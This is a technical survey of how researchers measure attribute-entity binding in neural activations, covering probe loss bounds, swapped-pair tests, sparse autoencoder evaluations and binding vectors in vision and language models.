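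$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(o \mid z)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(o \mid z)}{q(o \mid z)}\right] = H(O \mid Z) + D(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

The term $D(p \,\Vert\, q)$ measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative, so the loss is at least $H(O \mid Z)$. The activation therefore holds at least $H(O) - \mathcal{L}$ bits of binding information. A low loss on fresh data is good evidence that the activation holds this information, but a high loss may only mean that the probe is too weak.

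A code for 64 possible objects has far too many values for a single probe to have one output per value, so Huang and colleagues train a separate probe for each object. Each probe receives the activation and the true answers for all objects earlier in the list, and the probes' losses add up to the loss for the whole code. Withholding the earlier answers raised the total loss for one type of probe from 22.0 to 27.3 bits, probably because every picture in that experiment had exactly 18 objects, so the earlier answers narrow down the later ones.

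Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so no layer can hold more information about $O$ than the input does. By this standard, no representation of "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London" is better than the text itself. But researchers want to know how much of this information a fairly simple probe can extract, and the answer depends on the probe they choose. The same limit on information applies to an SAE, because its reconstruction is a function of the activation and so can lose pairing information but can't add any.

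### Eighteen objects in eight colours and eight shapes

The main experiment used DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. Huang and colleagues generated pictures from 8 colours and 8 shapes, which makes 64 possible objects. For each picture, they picked 6 colours and 6 shapes at random, then chose 18 of the 36 possible combinations so that each of those colours and shapes appeared at least once.

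The test pictures had 131 feature codes, none of which occurred in training. The codes were equally likely, so $H(F) = \log_2 131 = 7.0$ bits. For each code there are 8,058,525,440 ways to choose the 18 objects. This adds 32.9 bits of pairing information that the features do not determine, which brings $H(O)$ to 39.9 bits.

Take the quadratic probe on the image's summary vector. Its loss was 22.0 bits, so it recovered $39.9 - 22.0 = 17.9$ bits about the objects. A quadratic probe for the features had a loss of 1.6 bits and so recovered $7.0 - 1.6 = 5.4$ bits. The difference is 12.5 bits, about 38% of the 32.9 available. The other results follow in the same way, apart from small rounding differences:

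| Vectors | Probe | Loss on $O$ (bits) | $I(O;Z)$ (bits) | $I(O;Z \mid F)$ (bits) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Linear | 34.2 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| Summary | Quadratic | 22.0 | 17.9 | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| Summary | Deep network | 20.6 | 19.4 | 13.9 | 42.4% |
| All patches | Attention | 3.1 | 36.8 | 31.0 | 94.1% |

The deep network had about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe but extracted only 1.4 more bits. A quadratic probe can therefore extract most of the information that these probes can get from the summary vector.

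The 0.8% for the linear probe is too low. Huang and colleagues subtracted the same 5.4 bits of feature information from every result for the summary vector, although a linear feature probe recovered only 2.6 bits. Subtracting 2.6 instead would leave the linear probe with 3.1 bits, or about 9%. Neither number is a strict bound, since the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. The linear probe is far behind by either estimate, but describing its result as "almost nothing" exaggerates the gap.

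### Linear and quadratic probes

A linear probe scores a vector by a weighted sum of its entries. A quadratic probe computes $x^\top W x + b$, which also multiplies entries by one another. To see why that helps, suppose a vector stores one object at strength 2 and the other at strength 1, in random order. With the dimensions red, blue, circle and square, a red circle and a blue square give $(2,1,2,1)$ or $(1,2,1,2)$, while a red square and a blue circle give $(2,1,1,2)$ or $(1,2,2,1)$. Both pairings have the same average, $(1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5)$, so no linear probe can separate them. But the product

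$$(x_{\text{red}} - x_{\text{blue}})(x_{\text{circle}} - x_{\text{square}})$$

is always 1 for the first pairing and $-1$ for the second.

Huang and colleagues also tried a quadratic probe with one matrix for each colour and each shape, reused across objects. It scores a red circle by projecting the vector with the "red" matrix and the "circle" matrix, then taking the dot product of the two results. This probe had a sixth of the parameters and lost only 2.4 bits more. So the summary vector seems to encode many pairings in a regular way instead of storing each of the 64 objects separately, which is one reason to try bilinear dictionaries.

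Linear probes don't always fail, though. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) used pictures of two objects in 8 colours and 3 shapes. From a single vector per picture, linear probes ranked both objects above all absent ones in 92–99% of scenes, for both CLIP and DINOv2. They explain this by showing that each scene's vector is roughly a sum of object vectors, and that these contain something beyond colour and shape. When they subtracted each concept's average vector from CLIP's caption representations, the scores of probes for concepts fell from 100% to 6%, but probes for whole objects still scored 99%.

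Crowding is the most likely reason for the gap between the two studies, since a sum of 18 object vectors has much more interference than a sum of 2. The studies also score probes differently, and a probe that ranks the right objects first can still have a high loss in bits if it assigns them low probability. A linear probe's failure on a crowded scene is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks the pairing information.

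In some comparisons, the linear probe cannot succeed whatever the model represents. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether probes could tell if two image patches belong to the same object. A quadratic probe on DINOv2-Large was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". A linear probe did worse than the quadratic one, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the model represents the relation quadratically. But their linear probe scores each patch separately and adds the two scores. If patches from objects A and B score $a$ and $b$, the mixed pair scores $a + b$, which is halfway between the matching pairs' scores of $2a$ and $2b$, so no threshold can separate the mixed pair from both matching pairs. The quadratic probe also beat probes that first assigned each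 patch to an object or a class and then compared the assignments, and this result is more informative.

### One vector or all of them

The jump from 42.4% to 94.1% came from changing both the vectors and the probe. The attention probe learns a query for each object and, much like an attention head, uses it to take a weighted average of the patch vectors. A quadratic readout then takes that average as input. When the object was in the picture, its patch almost always received the largest weight.

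This makes the high figure less surprising. When a patch covers a single object, the color and shape in it must belong together, so the probe only has to find the right patch. This can work even if the model hasn't computed any relation between red and circle. The same shortcut is rarely available in text, because "Alice" and "Paris" are at different positions.

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, found that the contrast between pooled and separate vectors in DINOv2 also appears in SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The probe had to identify the colour and shape of one small target among 10 to 50 distractors. When the target was alone, every readout scored at least 99.6%. With distractors, readouts from pooled vectors did badly, while an attention readout did well. Michalkiewicz and colleagues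 attribute the pooled readouts' poor results to dilution. SigLIP has 729 patch vectors, so a change to the target that affects four of them moves the average of all 729 by only about half a percent of the change at those four.

The attention readout was much weaker on photographs. Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested readouts on naming the colours of two objects of the same kind in one picture, for example the animal above and the animal below. Both colours were correct in 17% of cases with the attention readout and about 4% with the pooled vectors. Even a readout given the location of the right object reached only 33%, partly because the colour labels are noisy.

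A dataset-wide average can also hide cases where activations hold little pairing information. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) trained probes like those of Li and colleagues. The probes correctly matched patches of small objects 97.5% of the time, but patches of the largest objects only 61.6%. The main cause of the drop was the distance between the patches. For text, it would make sense to report results separately by the number of tokens between an entity and its attribute.

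### Swapped pairs and held-out combinations

A probe can raise its ordinary accuracy by guessing pairings from the features. Michalkiewicz and colleagues saw this when they varied the distractors. The averaged vector's accuracy rose by 28 points when the number of distractors with the target's shape went from one to three, and fell by 25 points when they added distractors with the other possible target shape. The readout seems to have relied on the number of shapes of each kind in the picture.

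Swapped pairs remove this help. For each test picture, Michalkiewicz and colleagues made a second by swapping the target's colour or shape with another object's, which leaves the total number of each colour and shape unchanged. To count as correct, a readout had to be right on both pictures, which happens by chance 2.8% of the time. The two pooled vectors scored 3.2% and 3.5%. The attention readout scored 93.5%, and a readout given the target's location scored 99.3%.

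Both members of a swapped pair should be in the same part of the data split, so that the probe's score doesn't depend on whether it was trained on the same scene. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) describes this precaution for 355 pairs of construction hazard images.

Testing a probe on colour-shape combinations left out of its training data is stricter than testing it on new scenes. Huang and colleagues held out whole scenes, so a probe for red circles had still trained on red circles in other scenes. Their probe with shared colour and shape matrices could take the stricter test, because it can score a red circle after training only on other red objects and other circles. Uselis and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they trained networks to predict a scene's vector from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested the predictions on objects that had never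 occurred in training. Linear probes recovered the individual concepts from the predicted vectors more than 80% of the time in most conditions, but for image models they recovered the objects less than 20% of the time. CLIP and DINOv2 may therefore represent many combinations as special cases, so a probe that works for familiar pairs may fail on new ones.

A network with random weights is another useful control, because it preserves much of the information in its input without any training. In the caption experiment of Uselis and colleagues, linear probes identified the objects in 60% of cases from an untrained text encoder and in 100% from CLIP, so only the 40-point difference is due to training.

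### A geometric alternative

Training a probe for every object is laborious, so measuring binding from the geometry of the activations would be convenient. *The Binding Problem in Vision Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025 workshop) proposes a binding score based on the principal angles between concept subspaces, which measure how much two subspaces overlap. If the columns of each matrix, $A$ and $B$, are perpendicular unit vectors that span one of the subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $A^\top B$. For example, two planes that meet at a right angle in three dimensions share one line, so their cosines are 1 and 0. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines into a single number, which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces, 1 for identical ones and 0.5 for these two planes.

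The angles between feature directions alone cannot determine how much pairing information an activation holds. Suppose one model represents a dog chasing a cat as $\text{dog} + \text{cat}$, and another represents it as $2\,\text{dog} + \text{cat}$. Both use the same two directions at the same angle, but only the second representation can indicate which animal is chasing the other. This may be why *The Binding Problem in Vision Models* checks its score with linear and nonlinear probes, and adds a behavioural test on images that contain the same features in different pairings.

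The evidence on geometric measures is mixed. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, compared 26 vision models on a task that required matching shapes to positions. Accuracy had almost no correlation with how evenly a model's activations spread over the available dimensions ($r$ between 0.02 and 0.11). Such measures describe all of a model's activations together, and the angle between two particular concepts may be more useful. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* reports that overlap between concept directions correlates strongly with specific errors in Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models. A geometric score could therefore help predict which concepts a model will confuse, but it can't replace a measurement on swapped pairs.

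### What a good score leaves open

All of these probes need a vocabulary fixed in advance. An auditor who lists people and cities can measure how well an activation pairs them, but will not discover that it also pairs Alice with dishonesty. With natural data, the entropies are also unknown, so for photographs Huang and colleagues had to assume that objects occur independently. This is clearly false for objects such as forks and plates, which often appear together. Their estimates of 40–47% for photographs are therefore rougher than those for coloured shapes.

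A probe can also decode a pairing that the model doesn't use. When Li and colleagues took the component their probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of an image, a standard score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2. The drop suggests that the component matters, but they say they have not established a causal link.

Language models give more direct evidence that information can be decoded from activations without the model using it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model six entity-task pairs, then distracting text, then a question about one entity. The fully trained model answered 272 of 400 questions wrongly, but a linear probe on its activations picked the right task in 225 of those 272 cases.

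A model's output scores can still contain the correct pairing when its answer is wrong, so an error doesn't show that the pairing was lost on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple example. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1, and let the model give answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of $Z - 2$. The model always chooses 0, but the correct answer can be read from its second score, which is $-2$ when $Z = 0$ and $-1$ when $Z = 1$. When they trained one decoder on the model's final activations and another on its output scores, the activation decoder had no detectable advantage on the fully trained model's errors.

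They also pushed the activations from the model's answer towards the probe's answer. This corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a push of the same size in a random direction corrected 21. The probe's direction can therefore change the answer, but the model may normally get its answer from something else.

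## Testing whether pairings survive a sparse autoencoder

A probe on a raw activation measures how much pairing information is available to an SAE. Three further tests show what the SAE does with that information, and their results are easy to confuse. The first checks whether the model still answers correctly after an experimenter replaces its activation with the SAE's reconstruction. The second checks whether a probe can read the pairing from the complete code, meaning all the latents with their strengths. The third checks whether a single latent or a small set corresponds to the pairing, so that someone who reads the labels can see it. Only success on the third test helps an analyst directly, and an SAE can fail it while doing well on the other two.

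### Replacing the activation with its reconstruction

Take the two texts about Alice and Bob, each followed by the question of where Alice lives. Let $s$ be the model's output score for "Paris" minus its score for "London". It should be positive when Alice lives in Paris and negative after the swap. The difference between the two texts,

$$D = s(\text{original}) - s(\text{swapped})$$

cancels any general preference the model has for Paris. Suppose $s$ is $+5$ and $-3$ in the unmodified model, so that $D = 8$. With the SAE's reconstructions in place, $s$ becomes $+2$ and $+1.5$. The model now answers "Paris" both times and is right half the time, which could pass for a partial success. But $D$ has dropped to 0.5, so about 94% of the pairing's effect is gone.

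An SAE can reconstruct activations well on average and still lose the information about which attribute belongs to which entity. If an activation has length 10 and the component that marks a pairing has length 0.3, that component accounts for 0.09% of the squared length. An SAE that explains 99.9% of the variance could leave it out entirely.

The test needs a control, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, provide by replacing the activation with its average over many prompts. This should bring $D$ close to zero. If it doesn't, the pairing reaches the answer through some other layer or position, and the test at this site is uninformative. They also run the test in reverse and give the model only what the SAE left out:

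$$x \;\to\; \bar{x} + (x - \hat{x})$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. If the model still pairs people and cities correctly, the SAE has missed information that the model can use, which would be dark matter in the strict sense. A sharper test uses two texts with swapped pairs, adds the reconstruction from one to the remainder from the other, and checks which text's pairing the model's answer matches.

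### Probing the whole code

A linear probe on the code $z$ is easy to run, but we learn little if it succeeds. The decoder is linear, so if a direction $w$ works as a probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, then $W_{\text{dec}}^\top w$ gives the same result on $z$, apart from a constant. So if a linear probe works on the original activation, one will also work on the code of any SAE that reconstructs accurately enough.

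The code can even do better than the activation, because the encoder is nonlinear. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that when 100 of a million possible features are active at once, a nonlinear method in principle needs about 920 dimensions to recover the active ones, while a linear method needs about 20,000.

A more informative test replaces every strength in the code with 1 or 0 before training the probe, which treats the code as a literal bag of features. If a probe can recover the pairing from the strengths but not from the ones and zeros, the SAE has kept the pairing in a form that a list of active labels leaves out. A useful control is to train the probe on a code made with a dictionary of random directions. If it does just as well, the learned dictionary does not explain the result. The precautions for probes on activations, such as held-out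 combinations, apply here too.

### Looking for a latent

To find out whether a latent corresponds to a pairing, researchers usually compute an F1 score. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's active cases in which the pairing holds, and recall $R$ is the share of the cases with that pairing in which the latent is active. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match. "Best-F1" is the highest score that any latent reaches for a given class. With thousands of latents to choose from, some will match well by luck, so it is safer to pick the latent on one half of the data and score it on the other.

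The choice of negative examples can decide the outcome. Suppose someone uses ordinary web text to test whether a latent represents "Alice lives in Paris". A latent that responds to any mention of this Alice will look fairly good, since almost none of the negative examples mention her. But it can't distinguish the texts in a swapped pair, because it is equally active in both. The negatives should therefore include the swapped texts, and preferably only those.

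The pairing may also be encoded in how strongly a latent activates, or in several latents together. Makelov and colleagues have a way to look for it without labels. Given the codes for two prompts, they search for at most $k$ changes that bring the first activation as close as possible to the second. Each change removes one of the first prompt's latents or adds one of the second's. They then check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. For two prompts with swapped pairings, the smallest $k$ that reverses the answer would show how compactly the dictionary represents the pairing.

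### A small transformer that looks up facts

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports the most complete experiment on this question, and *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by one of the participants, gives the details. The model is an attention-only transformer with two layers, two heads per layer and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Each prompt contains 5 to 8 facts, such as "Alice lives-in Paris", each followed by a comma, and ends with a query such as "lives-in Alice ?". The query reverses the order of person and relation so that the model can't answer by finding an earlier occurrence of the same two tokens and copying what came next. After 16 million training examples, the model answered every test prompt correctly.

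At each comma, one head in the first layer collects the entity and the relation, which together serve as the fact's address, and the other collects the answer, or payload. Linear probes recovered the address from the first head with 100% accuracy but never recovered the payload from it. They recovered the payload from the second head with 100% accuracy. The second layer then compares the query with the address at every comma. The correct comma always scored highest, beating the runner-up by more than 100 points on average.

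To see how the model builds an address, the researchers averaged the first head's output for each of 1,000 combinations of entity and relation and fitted

$$\text{address}(E, R) \approx \mu + u_E + v_R$$

with one vector for each entity, one for each relation and a shared mean $\mu$. This explained 99.8% of the variance between combinations. The worst-fitting combination still had a cosine similarity of 0.992 with its prediction.

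Patching confirmed that the model uses these addresses. When the researchers copied an address that matched the query onto the comma of a different fact, the model no longer clearly favored either answer, since two commas now matched. When they also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the other fact's answer. The score of that answer minus the score of the original answer went from $-24.46$ to $+24.49$.

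They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 1,024 latents, about 8 of them active per position, on the output of the address head and on the residual stream after the first layer. The reconstructions explained 99.9% and 99.7% of the variance, and the model's accuracy did not suffer when they took the place of the activations. The search for individual latents went much less well:

| Variable | Where | Linear probe on the activation | Mean best-F1 |
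|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Address head | 100% | 0.585 |
| Relation | Address head | 100% | 0.778 |
| Entity and relation jointly | Residual stream | 100% | 0.195 |
| Payload | Residual stream | 100% | 0.958 |

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* presents this as a concrete case where the model uses a representation that a linear probe can decode but an SAE doesn't expose as clean features. But the write-up says that this is not a full dark-matter result.

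### How bad are these scores?

The 0.195 for the joint address is the most striking number, but it is weak evidence of a failure. In an additive code there is no joint direction to find. The formula implies, for example, that

$$\text{address}(\text{Alice}, \text{lives}) - \text{address}(\text{Alice}, \text{works}) = \text{address}(\text{Bob}, \text{lives}) - \text{address}(\text{Bob}, \text{works})$$

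so nothing in the address of "Alice lives" is specific to that combination. A dictionary that faithfully described the model would have one latent for each entity and one for each relation. The probe's perfect accuracy on the joint address is no argument against this. A linear probe can give every combination the sum of an entity score and a relation score. The correct combination then gets 2 points, those that share one part with it get 1, and the rest get 0.

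A dictionary with exactly the right latents would have scored about as badly on this measure, if the 1,000 combinations come from 100 entities and 10 relations, which fits the 100 possible payloads. Its latent for Alice would be active for all ten combinations that include her. As a detector of "Alice lives", that latent would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, which gives an F1 of 0.18, close to the measured 0.195.

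An SAE could have learned joint latents anyway, since an encoder with a threshold can keep a latent off unless both parts are present. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* discusses how sparsity can favour such latents. But this SAE was allowed 8 active latents, and 3 would have been enough for entity, relation and payload, so sparsity put little pressure on it to combine them. It also had only 1,024 latents, too few to give each of the 1,000 addresses and 100 payloads its own.

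The experiment also does not create the ambiguity that makes a bag of features lose a pairing. Each comma holds one fact, so swapping two cities changes the list of active latents at both commas.

The scores for the separate factors are more worrying. The best latent for an entity averaged only 0.585, even though linear probes find the model's entity and relation directions without error and two latents per position would be enough to describe an address. Crowding is a weak explanation for the low score, because a head in a model of this size normally has 128 dimensions, which is enough for 110 perpendicular directions.

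The average doesn't show what went wrong. A latent that responds to Alice with only four of the ten relations, and to nobody else, has an F1 of 0.57. So does a latent that always responds to Alice but has 60% of its activations on other people. The cause may be the number of latents allowed, because an SAE that can use eight latents for a two-part address can split each part among several latents without penalty. Retraining with $k = 2$ would test this, as would scoring small groups of latents together.

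The SAE seems to have kept the pairing but spread it across many latents. It clearly passes the replacement test. It almost certainly passes the probe test too, because the second layer finds the right fact by taking dot products with its input, and these are linear in the SAE's code apart from any normalisation. But it doesn't provide a short list of latents from which an analyst could read the address.

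### When the strength of a latent carries the order

A best-F1 score based only on whether latents are active can also miss a pairing that one latent expresses through how strongly it activates. The small transformer in *Order by Scale* copies two tokens in order and encodes that order in the weights it uses to sum them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained SAEs on this model. In one SAE, the strength of a single latent correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value.

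One latent can do this for every pair of tokens, even though the scheme adds no direction for order. This may be because each token's vector also contains a component for its position. If the weights are $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$, these components sum to $\alpha p_1 + (1-\alpha) p_2$, which moves along a fixed line as $\alpha$ changes. An SAE could learn the direction of that line, whatever the tokens are.

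Scaling the latent made the model swap its two outputs in 49.8% of all cases and in 77.8% of those where the latent was active. Scaling has no effect on an inactive latent, so the latent was active in about 64% of cases. In the other 36%, the order must be somewhere else in the code or in the reconstruction error. The single-latent test therefore succeeded only partly. Correlations with latent strength take little compute and should accompany any F1 score.

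### Who gave the book to whom

Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". If Mary gives the book instead, the answer is "John". The two versions form a swapped pair.

Three attributes describe each prompt: the giver's name, the receiver's name, and which of the two comes first (the position attribute). The position attribute is closest to a pure binding variable. If Mary is named before John, it alone determines who gives and who receives.

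For comparison, Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary using labels. Its direction for "Mary as receiver" is the average activation over all prompts where Mary receives, minus the overall average, and the other directions are computed the same way. Three of these directions were enough to approximate each activation well. Replacing one of them with another changed the model's answer as intended in more than 80% of cases at every site. A sparse description that keeps the roles apart therefore exists, but an SAE may not find it.

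SAEs trained on sentences of this type allowed only some control over the position attribute, and a little over the receiver's name, when the researchers changed up to six latents. SAEs trained on general web text often required changes to 32 or more, at which point the edit replaced most of the activation. These web-text SAEs gave only about as much control as baseline SAEs that were trained on the task sentences but had random, fixed decoder directions. The researchers did little tuning and studied a single task, so better SAEs might do better, but the test can distinguish a useful dictionary from a useless one.

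In one attention head, the SAEs split the position attribute into ten or more latents. Each was active for a small group of prompts with the same position value, and the groups overlapped little and had no apparent meaning. If ten such latents divide one value evenly, each has an F1 of 0.18, although together they identify the value perfectly. Some of the splits recurred across random seeds and training sets, so they were not just noise. In a toy model, Makelov and colleagues showed that an SAE with many suitably random latents can achieve a lower training loss than an ideal SAE with two latents for two clusters, even with unlimited data, so more training data would not prevent the splitting.

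The same head showed another problem, which the researchers call occlusion. The head uses both names, and removing either one changes the model's output by about the same amount. Yet across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs found many latents for receivers but few for givers. The vectors for receivers were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, latents for givers began to appear. Binding markers could be particularly vulnerable to occlusion if their vectors are small compared with those for the entities and attributes they connect.

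### Sets of latents that change too easily

Splitting and occlusion both complicate an obvious way to use swapped pairs, which is to compare which latents are active for each text. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found a further complication in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, where they compared the latents active on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so under a simple bag-of-features view the adjective should add latents without removing any.

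Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. The main results are for a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, but larger models, with up to 27 billion, showed similar trends. Top-k SAEs can't pass this test because they keep a fixed number of latents active, so each new one displaces an old one. SAEs without that constraint also failed. The failure isn't inevitable, though, since sufficiently wide SAEs did behave like bags of features on synthetic data.

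On the noun itself, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers now had an input close to zero, just short of activating; the lost latents had mostly not been strongly suppressed. In the middle layers, roughly 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier. Part of the explanation may therefore be that the model had already used the information, and the SAE covers only one layer. Bolik and colleagues consider two other explanations, interference between overlapping directions and the absorption of general latents by more specific ones, and judge both insufficient.

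This instability refutes the prediction that real SAEs give exactly the same set of latents whenever the concepts are the same, but it also makes a difference between two sets hard to interpret. If the word "yellow" can switch off 30% of the latents for "shovel", then a 30% difference between the latents at "Paris" in the two texts about Alice and Bob is not evidence that the SAE has represented who lives there, because the different preceding words may be enough to cause it. A fair comparison needs a baseline of edits that are about as large but don't change the pairing, such as replacing an adjective. The latents of interest are those that change reliably with the pairing but not with the baseline edits.

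### New combinations of familiar features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied how SAEs handle combinations of features that were absent from their training data. Their simplest case has three features, with two active at a time. The SAE trains on features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, and is then tested on features 1 and 3 together. Since feature 1 always appeared with feature 2 in training, an SAE can reconstruct its training data well without separating them, and this failure shows up only in the new combination.

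They generated activations by adding up known directions, so they could tell which part of the SAE was failing. To test the encoder, which estimates the active features in a single step, they replaced it with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code for each activation from scratch. FISTA stayed accurate on new combinations when it used the true directions, and a classifier trained on its codes was right about 97% of the time. But it brought no meaningful improvement when it used the directions in the SAE's learned dictionary. The problem was therefore the dictionary, which no change of encoder could fix.

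More data didn't help the SAEs either. In a test with 100 features, a classical method that alternates between FISTA and dictionary updates recovered the features almost perfectly from about a thousand examples, while the SAEs performed worse than a linear probe no matter how many examples they had. At 5,000 features, however, the classical method's directions were also poor.

The activations in these experiments are plain sums with no pairings, so the failure concerns which features are present, not which belong together. This failure still matters for binding tests because a swapped pair often contains one familiar combination and one unfamiliar one. If an SAE's training text often mentions the Eiffel Tower with Paris and hardly ever with Rome, its latents may describe "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" badly for reasons unrelated to binding. Tests can avoid this problem by using invented people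 with randomly assigned cities.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured the accuracy of a classifier on the full code (the probe test) and the performance of the single best latent (the single-latent test). On Gemma 2 2B they could run only ordinary text classification, where the classical method scored 95.8%, a probe on raw activations 95.6% and a top-k SAE 94.6%. They could not test new combinations on that model because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

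### Large language models

Zhang and McCoy (2026) come closest to a binding test of SAEs on large models in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They gave Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with every combination of 77 occupations and 5 verbs, and took the last-layer activation at the full stop. This setting suits the problem better than the small transformer with its separate commas, because one vector has to represent two people in different roles.

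The activations contain each person's role. On Qwen3-8B, linear probes correctly identified the subject and the object in 99.9% of sentences each. A probe using only information about which two people were present, and not their roles, would be right about half the time.

Zhang and McCoy then trained SAEs on these activations and looked for latents that matched a word in a role, such as "actor as subject". Separate latents for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" would be echo features. The quality score was the probability that a latent is more active in a sentence with the concept than in one without it. Top-k SAEs, which received no labels, scored 94–98% on the three language models and 73–93% on three models that produce sentence embeddings.

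These numbers look like good news, but they don't show that the SAEs kept the roles apart. Consider a latent that responds equally to "actor" in either role. For the concept "actor as subject", it is active in every positive example. Among the negative examples, the actor is the object in only 1 of 77, so the latent wrongly responds to about 1.3% of them. Counting ties as half, its score is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{77} \approx 99.4\%$$

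which is higher than any of the top-k SAEs achieved. If the negatives were only the swapped sentences, such as "the chef will see the actor", the same latent would score 50%. The data already contains sentences in both orders, so computing this stricter score would take little work, and it would be the most useful single addition to the evidence.

Even a good result would have limited scope, because Zhang and McCoy trained the SAEs on one sentence template, whereas most SAEs for large models are trained on web text. They measured how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations, but didn't test whether the models still answered questions about who saw whom when the reconstructions replaced the original activations.

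Other work on language models is suggestive at best. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examined SAE latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Some come in pairs with opposite directions, and which of the two is active often changes when the text moves to a new topic or entity. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with a latent from such a pair pushed the model towards whatever that latent had accompanied in the current text. When a language model compared the results with examples from the same text, it rated 2–5% of them unclear for the best pairs, versus 53–80% when the examples came from other texts.

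Such latents could act as temporary labels, much like shared identifiers, and a search for latents with a fixed meaning would miss them. Sun and colleagues say that their results don't prove a binding mechanism and that the latents may instead represent something general that is hard to describe. A swapped-pair test would help here too, because a latent that marks "the entity under discussion" should still activate with the same entity after two entities' attributes are swapped.

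In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues grouped SAE latents that tend to be active together. They found separate groups for concepts such as countries and for relations such as "capital city". When they combined a concept group with a relation group, the model gave the corresponding answer. This resembles the address in the small transformer, but it concerns facts that the model learned in training. The capital of France is the same in every prompt, so the latents don't have to represent which city belongs to which country in a given prompt.

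For pairings in the input text, there is a known structure to test for. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) used regression and patching to find a small subspace in which language models arrange facts in a grid, with one coordinate for the entity's index and another for the relation's. It did not use an SAE, so a natural next step is to check whether an SAE's reconstruction preserves a fact's place in the grid, and whether any latents vary with the two coordinates.

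None of these studies gives a large language model several facts along with their swapped versions, then runs the replacement, probe and single-latent tests on the same activations using an SAE trained on ordinary text. The evidence that pairings survive reconstruction comes mainly from a two-layer model with one fact per position, and the evidence that latents break up the relevant variables comes from that model and GPT-2 Small. Almost nothing is known about how SAEs for current models treat a vector that describes several people at once.

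## Reading pairings through the model's own binding vectors

An analyst can find pairings in an SAE only if its dictionary contains them. The alternative is to find whatever the model itself uses to link Alice to Paris and read the pairing from that. This is especially useful for shared identifiers, because they are the markers a dictionary is most likely to miss.

### Binding vectors and the swap test

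The approach goes back to Feng and Steinhardt's *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). They gave LLaMA-30B texts that place two people in capital cities without naming the cities, for example Alice in the capital of France and Bob in that of Thailand, and asked which city one of the two lives in. Their hypothesis was that the activation at each person or country is a sum of two parts, $Z = f(\text{content}) + b(k)$. For person $e$ and country $a$ in pair number $k$, this is

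$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $Z$ stacks the activations from all layers. The content part $f$ depends only on the word, so it is the same for Alice whichever pair she is in. The binding vector $b$ depends only on the number of the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model would look up his binding vector and retrieve the country whose vector matches. The two vectors of a pair don't have to be equal, as long as the model treats them as partners.

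We can't measure $b$ directly because we don't know how much of an activation is content, but differences between binding vectors are easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the first person's activation from the second person's and averaged the differences over 500 texts with random names. The names cancel out, which leaves $\Delta_E = b_E(1) - b_E(0)$, with pairs numbered from 0. The same procedure for countries gives $\Delta_A$.

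They then added $\Delta_E$ to the first person's activation and subtracted it from the second person's. This should exchange the two binding vectors and leave the names unchanged. The table gives the share of answers that still matched the original text.

| Intervention | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' binding vectors | 0% | 3% |
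| Exchange the people's binding vectors | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

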